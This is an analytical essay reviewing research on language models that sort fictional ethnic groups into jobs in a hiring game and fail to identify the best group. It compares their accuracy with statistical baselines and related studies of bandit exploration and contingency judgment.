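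Because real jobs aren't equally hard, the researchers asked GPT-4o what percentage of the population could succeed at each of the twenty jobs, then used its answers as the success rates for all four groups. The answers ranged from 6% to 87%, lowest for jobs like doctor and highest for jobs like janitor. GPT-4o had been the fairest model in the game with a 10% success rate, but with these rates it scored 0.82 under direct prompting, about the same as people in the original game, and 0.60 under chain-of-thought prompting. The test involved only one model, but it suggests that the sorting isn't just a product of an unusually easy game.

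In one version of the game, the model placed refugees in Canadian cities, and in another it assigned conscripts to four branches of an army. The index was about as high as in the hiring game. Both versions gave only feedback on whether each person had adapted, with no points or bonus, so the sorting doesn't depend on a promised reward. The army's branches, such as logistics and signals, also don't obviously differ in how much warmth they require. Warmth and competence may shape the stereotypes that form in the hiring game, but the models sort groups into other categories just as readily.

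Companies often run language models as agents that alternate between reasoning and using software tools. The researchers set up GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash this way with ReAct, a widely used method, and gave them a tool for making the hires. The indices were 1.11 for GPT-4o and 1.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the sorting also occurred when the models ran as agents.

### Personal details about the applicants

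In all the versions so far, a model knows only an applicant's group. Real applications contain much more, so Wu and colleagues used the refugee version to test whether more information makes a difference. The refugees belonged to the Taz, Udi, Ket and Tofa, real but very small peoples of Russia and its neighbors. The researchers chose them because a model is unlikely to have stereotypes about them. Some versions added a random age bracket, a level of education or both. Others added hair color and tattoo shape, which should not affect how well someone settles in a city.

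| Detail added | Average fall in the index |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |
| Hair color | 0.25 |
| Tattoo shape | 0.44 |
| Hair color and tattoo shape | 0.42 |

The paper concludes that relevant details help more than irrelevant ones. This holds for the two pairs, but a tattoo's shape helped as much as a person's age. Much of the effect may come simply from having another detail to consider. The models also differed, with Gemini and Claude staying at around 0.7 while most of the others came close to random assignment.

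The improvement may reflect a shift from one kind of discrimination to another. Success in these games still depended on luck, so age and education predicted it no better than ethnic group did. A model that stopped sorting by group may have started sorting by age or education with as little reason, and the index wouldn't show this because it measures only sorting by group. An employer could therefore see the index fall even though the model had replaced ethnic discrimination with age discrimination.

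### Did the models do anything wrong?

When all groups are equally good, every way of filling the forty jobs earns 36 points on average. The opening message asked for as many good hires as possible, so no model made an error by that standard.

The prompt also describes applicants only by their village and mentions that jobs need different skills, which more or less encourages a model to look for a connection between village and skill. Someone who doesn't know that the groups are equal has good reason to repeat choices that worked.

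All this is correct as far as points go. People spread their hires more widely than the models did and gained no points by it, so the gap between them is not evidence that people play better. But people had the same limited information, so the prompt can't explain why the models sorted so much more.

Wu and colleagues answer that the stated goal leaves out the interests of the Wekis, who have reason to care which group the doctors come from even though the mayor does not. Nine in ten Wekis would have made good doctors, but in a heavily sorted city almost none of them gets the chance. The researchers call this unequal distribution of opportunities allocational bias, and argue that it then lends support to false beliefs about the groups. The records of such a city show plenty of Wekis doing well as janitors and hardly any working as doctors, so someone reading them could easily conclude that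 Wekis are naturally suited to cleaning.

I think this reply succeeds, but it applies with different force to different results.

If each employer's model sorts the groups into jobs differently, a Weki whom one employer never considers for medicine may find another that prefers Wekis. The harm is greater when a model sorts the groups the same way every time, as GPT-4o and Gemini did with real racial labels, because the same people then lose out with every employer.

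The scores also measure only whom a model hires, not its opinions of the groups. A model could keep choosing Rekus as doctors because it had chosen them before, even if it would state no view of the Wekis when asked. A model in this game cannot determine that the groups are equal. When groups differ, settling early on one group for each kind of job can mean missing good hires as well as limiting opportunities, and there is a right answer to which group is best.

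## Asking the models which group is best at each job

Wu and colleagues also ran a version of the game in which the groups really differed. Each group's members succeeded 90% of the time in one job category and 85%, 80% and 75% of the time in the other three. No two groups shared a best category or a worst one. The table shows one possible arrangement, with a typical job for each category.

| | Doctor | Lawyer | Childcare aide | Janitor |
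|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tufa** | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| **Aima** | 75% | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| **Reku** | 80% | 75% | 90% | 85% |
| **Weki** | 85% | 80% | 75% | 90% |

Every group averages 82.5% over the four categories, so none is better overall. A manager who picks groups at random makes 33 good hires in 40 on average, while one who knows the whole table and follows it makes 36.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played 30 games of 40 rounds under direct prompting and another 30 under chain-of-thought prompting. At the end of each game, the researchers picked one job at random from each of the four categories and asked the model, "Which group do you think is most likely to succeed at the job of ..." The full record of hires and results was still in the conversation, along with any reasoning the model had written. The researchers asked each question without showing the model the other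 three, so that no answer could influence another. They then repeated the experiment with games of 80 rounds and told the models about the extra rounds.

Two models, two prompts, 30 games and four questions make 480 answers for each length of game. The table shows how often the models named each group, in percent, with the paper's 95% margins of error.

| Rounds | Model and prompt | Best group | Second | Third | Worst |
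|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | GPT-4o, direct | 28 ± 8 | 20 ± 7 | 26 ± 8 | 27 ± 8 |
| 40 | GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 28 ± 7 | 35 ± 8 | 18 ± 7 | 20 ± 7 |
| 40 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct | 23 ± 8 | 31 ± 8 | 23 ± 8 | 23 ± 7 |
| 40 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, chain-of-thought | 27 ± 8 | 30 ± 8 | 19 ± 7 | 24 ± 8 |
| **40** | **All answers** | **26.3** | **29.0** | **21.5** | **23.3** |
| 80 | GPT-4o, direct | 24 ± 8 | 23 ± 8 | 32 ± 8 | 21 ± 7 |
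| 80 | GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 28 ± 7 | 30 ± 7 | 33 ± 8 | 10 ± 9 |
| 80 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct | 27 ± 9 | 30 ± 10 | 18 ± 8 | 25 ± 9 |
| 80 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, chain-of-thought | 26 ± 8 | 39 ± 9 | 14 ± 6 | 21 ± 7 |
| **80** | **All answers** | **26.2** | **30.5** | **24.4** | **18.9** |

The models named the best group about as often as the 25% expected from guessing, which falls within all eight margins of error. Neither written reasoning nor a longer game clearly helped. In both the shorter and longer games, the models named the second-best group slightly more often than the best one, which is odd because any real knowledge of the groups should favor the best.

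Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure of exploration, in which the first few results influenced the models so strongly that they didn't look for something better. That may be right, but a score near 25% could have other causes, including one unrelated to the models.

### How often a careful manager would be right

Forty hires spread evenly over four groups and four job categories give two or three hires per combination. Because most people succeed, such a game produces only about seven failures, on average fewer than two per category. The manager's view of which group makes the best doctors then depends on which groups happened to have the one or two failures in that category.

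Wu and colleagues compare the models only with guessing. They don't report how well a good learner could do in the same game, but we can calculate this from the success rates. Suppose the manager has hired two people from each group for jobs like doctor and names the group with the most successes, picking at random when groups tie.

The best group has a perfect record with probability $0.9^2=0.81$, but the other groups have perfect records with probabilities of 0.72, 0.64 and 0.56, so ties are common. At least two groups have perfect records about nine times in ten, and all four do about one time in five. The manager therefore picks the best group only 38% of the time even when that group's record is perfect. The overall chance of picking the best group is then about $0.81\times0.38\approx0.31$, and the rare cases where it wins with a single success add very little.

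The next table extends the calculation to longer games. The row for 150 hires uses a normal approximation, and the others are exact.

| Hires per group in each category | Rounds in the game | Manager names the best group | Manager names the worst group | True success rate of the group named, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 0 | 25% | 25% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 32 | 31% | 19% | 83.5% |
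| 3 | 48 | 34% | 17% | 83.9% |
| 5 | 80 | 39% | 14% | 84.6% |
| 150 | 2,400 | 90% | Almost never | 89.5% |

A game of 40 rounds falls between the rows for two and three hires. A manager who explored perfectly evenly and read the record without error would therefore name the best group about a third of the time and the worst group almost a fifth of the time.

The manager would need even more hires to show that the leading group is really better than the runner-up. Suppose we want an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 85% with a standard statistical test at the 5% level. The number of hires needed from each of the two groups is roughly

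$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.90\times0.10+0.85\times0.15)}{(0.90-0.85)^2}\approx 680.$$

With sixteen combinations of group and category, that comes to about 11,000 hires. The models had 40 or 80.

A third isn't a strict upper limit for the 40-round game. A manager could stop trying a group after an early failure and use the remaining hires to compare the others. A manager who knew that each group was best at exactly one category could also combine evidence across categories, since a group that is clearly the best at law can't also be the best at medicine. The models didn't have this information, and an employer wouldn't either.

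### How the models compare with the careful manager

If the 480 answers were independent of one another, the 26.3% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. But answers from the same game share a hiring record. A model that gives each category its own group is in effect dealing out four names to four jobs. If it does so at random, the number of correct names in a game varies somewhat more than with four separate guesses, and the margin grows to about 4.5 points. (A model that names the same group all four times is right exactly once, whatever it has seen.)

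Using the wider margin, the models' true accuracy for 40 rounds could be between about 22% and 31%. The careful manager's 33% is just above that range, so the models probably did worse than they could have. But most of the gap between their 26% and a perfect score exists because the game is short.

The 80-round games are stronger evidence against the models. The careful manager reaches 39% accuracy there, while the models remained at 26%, and sampling error can't explain a gap of 13 points. Wu and colleagues instead emphasize that the models' accuracy didn't differ significantly between the 40-round and 80-round games. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because even if the models' accuracy had risen from 33% to 39%, like the careful manager's, samples of this size would have shown a significant difference only about half the time.

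There is also some sign that the models learned a little. After 80 rounds, they named the worst group as the best 18.9% of the time, about 6 points below chance and outside even the wider margin. A careful manager would do about as well after 32 rounds.

This figure is weak evidence. It comes largely from GPT-4o under chain-of-thought prompting, which named the worst group only 10% of the time, while the other three settings averaged 22%. It is also one of eight shares, four for each of two game lengths, so it could stand out by luck. And if the same groups were best at the same jobs in every game, a model's slight initial preference for certain names could raise or lower the shares without any learning.

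Counting right answers also treats the second-best group and the worst as equally wrong, although an employer would much rather hire from the second-best. Weighting each group by its true success rate takes care of this. For the 40-round games, the groups that the models named would succeed at an average rate of

$$\frac{0.263\times0.90+0.290\times0.85+0.215\times0.80+0.233\times0.75}{1.001}\approx0.83,$$

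where the divisor corrects for rounding in the four shares. The 80-round games also give 0.83. An employer who followed the models' answers for 100 hires would get about 83 good ones, compared with 82 or 83 from guessing and 90 from always picking the best group. The advice is nearly worthless, but the careful manager's advice after 40 rounds would produce only about one more good hire in 100.

### Three reasons for a wrong answer

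A model could answer wrongly because it explored too little, because it misread the record it had, or because no record of that length could show which group was best. All three may have contributed.

Suppose a model settles on one group for each job category after a few lucky results and hires almost nobody else for those jobs. It then has about ten results for that group and next to none for the others. If it names that group as the best, and early luck decided which group it was, it will be right about one time in four. This is close to the observed 26%, and Wu and colleagues favor this explanation.

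(A one-sided record isn't quite as useless as this suggests. Someone who knew in advance that the four success rates were 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% could judge ten results from a single group against that scale, keep the group after nine or ten successes, and otherwise guess one of the others. This would be right about 34% of the time, about as often as with an even record. Without that knowledge, eight successes out of ten look perfectly good.)

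The paper reports the models' answers in these games but not their hires. It gives no Stratification Index for these games and doesn't say how often a model named the group it had hired most. The models probably sorted here too, since the same two sorted heavily when all groups were equal, and differences this small are unlikely to have stopped them. But that inference doesn't show that their hires caused their answers.

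There is evidence of this link in human players. In the simpler game in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes* (Bai, 2022), people who had dealt mostly with one group reported larger differences between groups that were in fact equal. The correlation was about 0.6 among 100 people in the first experiment and 0.4 among 2,005 in the second. Both figures combine people from different conditions, so they partly reflect the difference between people who chose which groups to deal with and people who met the groups evenly. The same check could easily be run on the language models using the game records.

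Misreading is a different kind of failure, in which the model has the evidence but draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a model has hired ten Rekus for jobs like doctor, of whom eight did well, and three Tufas, who all did well. A model that picks the group with the most successes will name the Rekus. But if it starts from the flat beta curve that Thompson sampling uses, the expected success rate is $9/12=0.75$ for the Rekus and $4/5=0.80$ for the Tufas, so the Tufas are the better guess, although an uncertain one.

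A model could also misread the record by counting a group's successes as janitors when judging its members as doctors. Or it could mistake an early guess in its own written reasoning for a finding, as an employee might when reading old notes.

Too little information would affect everyone equally. It explains most of the models' errors after 40 rounds, since the careful manager would also be wrong two times in three. It can't explain the whole shortfall after 80 rounds. The rest must come from how the models explore, how they read the record, or both.

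### Whether more exploration would have paid

Wu and colleagues write that the models failed to adapt their exploration for better long-term benefits. In this game, those benefits are very small. Suppose a manager with 80 vacancies fills the first 40 by trying all groups evenly, then fills the other 40 from whichever group has the best record in each category. The first half brings 33 good hires and the second about 33.5, because the groups the manager picks succeed about 83.7% of the time instead of 82.5%.

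A cleverer strategy could do a little better, but even knowing the best groups from the start would gain a model at most 6 points over random hiring in 80 rounds. A model whose only goal is to make good hires therefore has little reason to explore for long. The models had that goal throughout the game and were asked about the best groups at the end.

This affects what the test can show about a model's competence. Finding the best option and collecting the most reward along the way are related tasks, but they call for different amounts of exploration. A person who wants a good dinner tonight might return to a familiar restaurant, while someone writing a restaurant guide has to try the others. Wu and colleagues had the models try to collect the most reward, then asked them which group was best at each job.

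An employer may well do the same, letting a model fill vacancies for a year with instructions to make good hires and then asking it which universities produce the best engineers. The model's failure to explore wouldn't harm the hiring, but it would make the later answer unreliable. The identification test is therefore realistic in this respect, though it's a poor test of how well the models could have learned about the groups if asked to.

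### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The easiest experiment would be to give the models' existing records to a simple program that calculates each group's expected success rate and names the group with the highest. If the program did no better than the models, the records must have been uninformative, but if it did clearly better, the models had misread them. The program could also play the game, which would show how much information a good learner can collect in 40 or 80 rounds.

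Researchers could also give a model an evenly collected record and ask the same question, just as Bai had some players meet ten people from each group. This would remove the model's own exploration from the test. With 40 results, though, even a perfect reader would be right only a third of the time, and it would take a large sample to distinguish that from 26%. With 2,400 results, a careful reader would be right nine times out of ten, so a model that still scored near 25% would be misreading the record. To spare the model the much longer text, researchers could give it a table of successes and failures.

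Larger differences between the groups would have a similar effect without more hires. If the best group succeeded 90% of the time and the others 10%, a manager with two hires from each group would name the best one 93% of the time, instead of 31%. Human players in Toma City mostly found the best group when the differences were large, so a model that failed to find it would have a problem that people don't.

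Another experiment in Wu and colleagues' paper suggests that models can match groups to jobs under some conditions. Each group was suited to a hidden job category. A bonus for variety lowered the models' success rate, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the bonus penalizing correct choices. So the models were apparently making a fair number of correct choices without the bonus. But the researchers measured hiring success and didn't ask the models which group was best at each job, so we don't know whether the models would have answered correctly.

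No people took the identification test. In Wu and colleagues' paper, 200 people played each of three versions of the game: the ordinary one, one with a 10% success rate and one with a bonus for variety. The groups they hired from were equally good in all three. Giving people the test would show whether the failure is peculiar to models, though not why the models failed. About 180 people answering four questions each, and about 180 games by the models, would give a good chance of detecting a difference between 26% and 33%. Wu and colleagues ran 120 games at each length.

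The question also needs a control. It asks which group is most likely to succeed, so a model that follows the instruction has to name one even if it has no idea. Suppose all four groups have perfect records in medicine after 40 rounds. The sensible answer is that the groups look equally good, but the researchers would have to count that as a failure to answer. A model that picks a group at random instead will usually be wrong, even if it holds no false belief.

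Offering "I cannot tell" as an answer would help to distinguish guesses from opinions. A model that chose it for most jobs after 40 rounds would show good judgment, while one that confidently named a group each time would have the problem that Wu and colleagues describe. Researchers could also ask, as in Bai's experiments, how many times out of 100 each group would succeed. A model could then give all the groups the same number, and if the numbers differed, researchers could see by how much.

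It is unclear whether newer models would do better on this test. They generally sorted more in the game with equal groups, so they might have even less evidence about the groups they passed over. But they might be better at reading a record, or at recognizing that it is too short. Research on simpler bandit tasks separates gathering evidence from using it, which gives a better idea of which weakness matters more.

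### From the answer to the next hire

Nobody acted on the models' answers in the experiment, but an employer who asks such a question usually wants to know whom to hire.

In the first table, Tufas succeed as doctors 90% of the time and Rekus 80%. By the end of the game, a model might have hired six Rekus for medical jobs, five of whom did well, and two Tufas, one of whom did well. If asked which group is most likely to succeed as doctors, the model would name the Rekus. That answer is wrong, though reasonable given the results the model has seen.

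The employer follows the advice and fills the next twenty medical posts with Rekus. On average, sixteen of them do well, which brings the Rekus' record to 21 successes in 26 hires. The Tufas' record is still one success in two. If the employer asks again, the model will have far more evidence about the Rekus, but its comparison of the groups will still depend on the same two Tufa hires.

The new results are also unlikely to alarm the employer. Even the worst group succeeds at a job 75% of the time, so if the model had named the Aimas, there would have been about a nine in ten chance that at least three of the first five Aimas hired did well. Almost any answer the model gives will seem to work to an employer who doesn't know that another group would succeed 90% of the time.

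People's answers after the hiring game reflected their earlier decisions in much the same way. The players in Bai and colleagues' study assigned imaginary new applicants to jobs about as unevenly as they had assigned applicants during the game, though that alone doesn't prove that each group got the same jobs as before.

For a language model, the connection could be even more direct, because its answer may become an instruction. If an employer writes "prefer Rekus for medical posts" into the prompt for the next round of hiring, the model no longer has to infer that preference from past results. An opinion based on a few lucky or unlucky hires becomes company policy, and the two Tufa results behind it may not appear in the new conversation.

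Tufas would still succeed as doctors 90% of the time if anyone hired them. The employer's belief about them would be self-confirming, because each time the employer asks for advice and follows it, the Rekus get the medical jobs again, and the next answer is based on a longer record of Reku doctors.

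## Whether models gather too little evidence or misread the evidence they have

In the hiring game, the models named the best group only 26.3% of the time, though even a careful manager would name it only about a third of the time. The models may have gathered too little evidence or misread what they had, and better evidence would correct only the first problem.

Researchers have studied both problems in simpler settings, mostly unrelated to hiring. In bandit tasks, a model has to collect its own evidence by choosing which buttons to press or planets to visit. In judgment tasks, researchers give the model a complete record and ask what it shows.

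### Early experiments with five buttons

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit task with five buttons. One button paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%, and most games lasted 100 presses. The researchers tried dozens of combinations of model, prompt and temperature. They counted the games in which a model never pressed the best button in the second half. Such a model is unlikely to recover in a longer game.

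With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 failed in this way in five games out of ten. Thompson sampling and another standard method, Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), did so in only 1% or 2% of games. UCB scores each option by its average result so far plus a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds played and $n$ is the number of times it has tried that option. It always picks the option with the highest score, so it keeps returning to options it has rarely tried until it has enough results to rule them out.

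Suppose a manager has hired six Rekus as doctors, of whom five succeeded, and two Tufas, of whom one succeeded. The Rekus score $0.83+0.83=1.67$ and the Tufas $0.50+1.44=1.94$, so UCB would select a Tufa for the next post, despite the Tufas' worse record.

Only one combination of model and prompt led to good exploration in the button experiments. It used GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted at exploring, asked for written reasoning, and replaced the list of past results with a tally for each button. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that the tally was important, but the direct evidence for this is thin. In games of 200 presses, GPT-4 abandoned the best button in about 5 of 40 games with the list and 1 of 40 with the tally, a difference that could easily be chance.

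If the tally does matter, models explore poorly partly because they misread their evidence, since a model that loses count of its results can't tell which buttons it has tried too little. The hiring game also provided no tally, and a model would have needed one covering sixteen combinations of group and job category.

### Greedy choices and unused knowledge

A greedy player always picks the option that has done best so far. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for this habit in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, which tested Gemma2, a family of fairly small Google models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In games with ten buttons and 50 presses, the two larger models tried 6.5 buttons on average when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, all three models tried only about 2.5. The models rarely tried a new button after the first ten presses.

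The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever button appeared most in its history. It pressed that button up to 96% of the time, even when the button gave low rewards, while the largest model did so only 14% of the time. A weak model with this tendency might keep hiring Rekus simply because most of its past hires were Rekus.

Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write down the UCB method, calculate the scores and then act on them. It calculated the right button 87% of the time. Even then, it usually pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, and it pressed the button it had calculated was right only about one time in five.

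The researchers then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever reasoning and choices lead to higher rewards. Afterwards the smallest model tried more buttons and, in histories with little repetition, chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%. It still explored less than it should have, but an extra reward for pressing untried buttons during training raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

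Having the models try every button once at the start was a simpler change, and it improved their play the most. The largest Gemma2 then played almost as well as UCB. It could evidently choose well once it had a result for every button, so its main weakness was in gathering evidence. A single result per option would help much less in the hiring game, because most first hires would succeed and leave the groups tied.

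A third possible cause of failure, besides gathering too little evidence or misreading it, is that a model doesn't act on what it has calculated. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They tested gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on a grid where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They used the model's internal activity to estimate what information it had about its situation, and inferred from its moves which positions it favored. They then measured how far each move fell short of the best move according to those two estimates.

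Over 3,194 moves, reasoning reduced this shortfall by about 40%, although the model's position became harder to read from its internal activity. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still tried to go through it. Okcu and colleagues caution that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure. Researchers may also find information in a model that the model doesn't use. Still, the results suggest a model could name the Tufas as the best doctors and keep hiring Rekus.

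### Settling on one of two options

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) reduced the task to a choice between two planets, X and Y, where a space explorer might find gold. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 played 200 games of 100 rounds under each condition and answered with a single letter. Both planets had gold 25% of the time in one version, while in the other X had it 75% of the time and Y 25%.

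When the planets were equal and the temperature was zero, the models chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games. This pattern is lost when results are averaged across games. At one setting, DeepSeek visited each planet half the time overall, but it chose mostly X in some games and mostly Y in others. People also averaged about half, but they varied much less from one player to the next.

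Three out of four of these visits found nothing, whereas most hires in the main version of the hiring game succeeded. Yet after a failed visit, DeepSeek and Gemini changed planets only 3% of the time. Frequent success therefore can't fully explain why models settle early.

When the planets differed, the models chose the better one 95% to 98% of the time at zero temperature. This may not reflect learning, because the better planet was X, which they almost always chose first. To test whether the models could abandon a bad first choice, Wang and colleagues would have needed to make Y the better planet.

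Raising the temperature made the models switch more. With equal planets, DeepSeek left after 15% of failures at a temperature of 2, compared with 3% at zero. To see whether its strategy had changed too, the researchers fitted a simple learning model. After each visit, the estimate $V$ for that planet moves part of the way towards the result $r$:

$$V_{\text{new}}=V+A(r-V).$$

With a learning rate $A$ of 0.2, for example, one failure lowers an estimate of 0.5 to 0.4. A second number measures how strictly the player follows the higher estimate.

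In the game with equal planets, the learning rates were low (0.09 to 0.22), and strictness was at its maximum at every temperature. The fitted player changes its estimates slowly but follows them closely, so an early preference lasts. Wang and colleagues conclude that a higher temperature mainly changes how the behavior looks and leaves the strategy unchanged.

That conclusion needs two qualifications. The researchers capped strictness at 5, so a fall from a much higher value to just above 5 would not have shown up. Gemini was also a clear exception in the game with unequal planets. At the highest temperature, its strictness fell to 0.93, and it found gold about 50 times per game instead of 74. The extra randomness made it visit the worse planet more often, and it did not benefit from what it learned there.

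Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, used a smaller difference between the agents. In each game, a model passed each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two other agents. One agent answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 games. In every round, the model saw how often it had used each agent and how well that agent had done.

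All three models tended to pick one agent within the first few rounds and stay with it. The number of times they used the better agent was usually near 0 or 50, and Choi and colleagues report that the models often stayed with the worse agent. UCB used the better agent most of the time but still tried the other. The models had a tally here, so a tally alone doesn't prevent early commitment.

Some mistakes were unavoidable, since even a player who gave each agent 25 questions would find the better one only about 76% of the time. A player who tried each agent once and kept the winner, choosing at random after a tie, would find it 55% of the time. The models lost much of that difference in accuracy by committing so early, though picking the wrong agent means only about five fewer correct answers in 50.

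In further experiments with groups of agents, Choi and colleagues told the models to balance exploration and exploitation. With this instruction, the models often did worse than random choice would have. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that models committed early in other interactive tasks too. In one, Qwen2.5-7B had to find the highest point of a hidden landscape, but it often found a lower peak and spent most of its remaining tries nearby.

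### When a name takes the place of a test

Language models read the names of the options in a bandit task, which standard bandit methods ignore. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how much this matters, using three options labelled with random strings, ranks or descriptions. In a farming version, the three fields yielded 75, 50 and 25 on average. In the helpful condition, the best field was called "Productive Grassland" and the worst "Arid Desert". In the misleading condition, these two names were swapped.

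The table shows how much of the possible yield the models lost in this version. A model that always chose the best field would score 0, one that always chose the worst would score 1, and random choice would score 0.5. UCB scored 0.15.

| Labels | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, helpful | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, misleading | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
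| Descriptions, helpful | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Descriptions, misleading | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.15 |

In these games each field gave the same yield every time, so a model could have found the best one by trying each field once. OLMo's score of 0.97 means that it almost never left the worst field, because the field had an attractive name. Gemini mostly matched UCB whatever the labels were, but it wasn't immune. When it had to recommend clothing and the descriptions were misleading, it scored 0.56. (Each condition had only ten games, so small differences between these scores mean little.)

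The models explored much more when all the yields were negative numbers, even though the fields' ranking stayed the same. Austin and colleagues suggest that models have learned from their training text what a normal reward looks like, and take any positive number as a sign that things are going well. Each result in the hiring game was worth one point or zero, so the models never saw a negative score that could have signaled that things were going badly.

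Invented names like Tufa and Weki are closer to random strings, but the names of real universities or ethnic groups carry associations, as "Productive Grassland" does. A model that explores well among invented groups might still stop exploring when a name on a real application suggests the answer.

### Gathering and reading in the same game

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measured both weaknesses in one task. A player has four buttons that light up red or green when pressed. One shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player must name the unusual button, and only this final answer counts. As in the identification test, guessing would be right 25% of the time.

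The researchers calculated that a perfect player would find the button 67.8% of the time. They then calculated how often a perfect reader would have found it from the results each player had collected. The drop from 67.8% to that figure is the loss from gathering evidence, and any further drop to the player's own accuracy is the loss from reading it.

| Player | Lost in gathering | Lost in reading | Accuracy |
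|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect player | 0 | 0 | 68% |
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points | 61% |
| Models with long reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points | 60% |
| The same models with little reasoning | 8.1 points | 13.8 points | 46% |

(The last row adds back the average improvements from long reasoning, and both model accuracies come from subtracting the losses from 67.8%.)

Long reasoning recovered most of the points that models lost by misreading evidence (10.9 points), but only 3.0 of the points they lost in gathering it. People gathered evidence well but misinterpreted it, while the reasoning models mostly had trouble gathering it. Every model lost more points in gathering than people did, though for one model the difference could have been due to chance.

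The result matches the other bandit studies less closely than it seems to, because gathering evidence poorly meant something different here. Exactly one button was unusual, so the best strategy was to keep pressing the most likely one until the results confirmed it or ruled it out. The models did this less than people did. In the hiring game, by contrast, the models kept returning to a favorite. A manager in that game also learns nothing about the Tufas from the Rekus' good record as doctors, whereas a player who confirms that one button is unusual knows that the other three are not. In both tasks, the models didn't choose the tests that would have taught them most.

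Guiomar and colleagues' task answers one objection to the hiring game, that models have no reason to explore when they earn points for good hires. In their task, the presses earned nothing and served only to find the answer, and the models were still worse than people at gathering evidence.

### Two groups with equally good records

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the evidence instead of having them gather it. They showed them 39 statements about the behavior of two animal communities, then asked them to choose a teammate from one of the communities.

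| | Good deeds | Bad deeds | Share of good deeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community A | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Community B | 9 | 4 | 69% |

The communities behave equally well, so the researchers treat an even split of choices as the neutral answer.

People who read such statements often come to think worse of the smaller group. Psychologists call this an illusory correlation, which means seeing a link between two things when the evidence contains none. The classic explanation is that bad deeds by members of B are the rarest events in the table, so people notice and remember them more.

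Another explanation is pseudocontingency, in which people reason from the totals. Most of the statements are about A, and most describe good deeds, so A seems to be associated with good deeds. But the totals can't show this, because they would be the same if A had 14 good deeds and 12 bad ones, and B had 13 good deeds and no bad ones.

A second task had the same structure, with 16 good and 8 bad reports about a large company and 8 good and 4 bad about a small one. The table shows how often people and some of the nine models chose the group with fewer statements.

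| Who chose | Community B | Smaller company |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% |
| Average of nine models | 15% | 31% |

Asking the models to reason step by step moved their average about 11 points closer to the human figure for the communities and 3 points closer for the companies.

But choosing A isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who starts with the flat beta prior used in Thompson sampling would expect a good deed from A with probability $19/28=0.679$ and from B with probability $10/15=0.667$. The gap is tiny, but someone who always picks the group with the higher probability would choose A every time. The even split is therefore a poor standard for judging whether a choice is sensible, even though it fairly reflects what the table shows about the groups.

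One of Mai and colleagues' control tests largely meets this objection. They changed A's record to 16 good deeds and 8 bad ones, so that B became the slightly better bet on the same calculation. GPT-4o still chose B only 22% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 31%. (A reader who began with a firm expectation that half of all deeds are good could still defend choosing A.)

When both communities had 13 statements, the same two models chose the community with the better record about 70% of the time. When the numbers and records were both equal, most choices were close to an even split. So the models can use proportions, but when the groups differ in size, they tend to favor the one with more good results.

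This matters for the identification test because GPT-4o was one of the two models in it. GPT-4o might well name the group it has hired most when its hiring record is lopsided. But this misreading largely disappears when the groups have equal numbers, so collecting evidence evenly would also help the model interpret it correctly.

### A treatment that does nothing

A balanced table doesn't always protect against error. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, used the contingency judgment task, in which people see a series of cases and judge whether one thing causes another. This is the paper's example of a medicine that makes no difference:

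| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the medicine | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take it | 40 | 60 |

The apparent effect is the recovery rate with the medicine minus the rate without it, or $0.40-0.40=0$. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro read 1,000 scenarios of this kind, each listing 20 to 100 patients, and rated the treatment's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was always 0.

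GPT-4o-mini's ratings averaged 76, Claude's 41 and Gemini's 33. GPT-4o-mini never answered 0, while Claude answered 0 4.6% of the time and Gemini 20.5%. Ratings for invented medicines and diseases were at least as high as those for established drugs such as paracetamol. A model might reasonably rely on what it already knows about established drugs, but prior knowledge can't explain its ratings for the invented ones.

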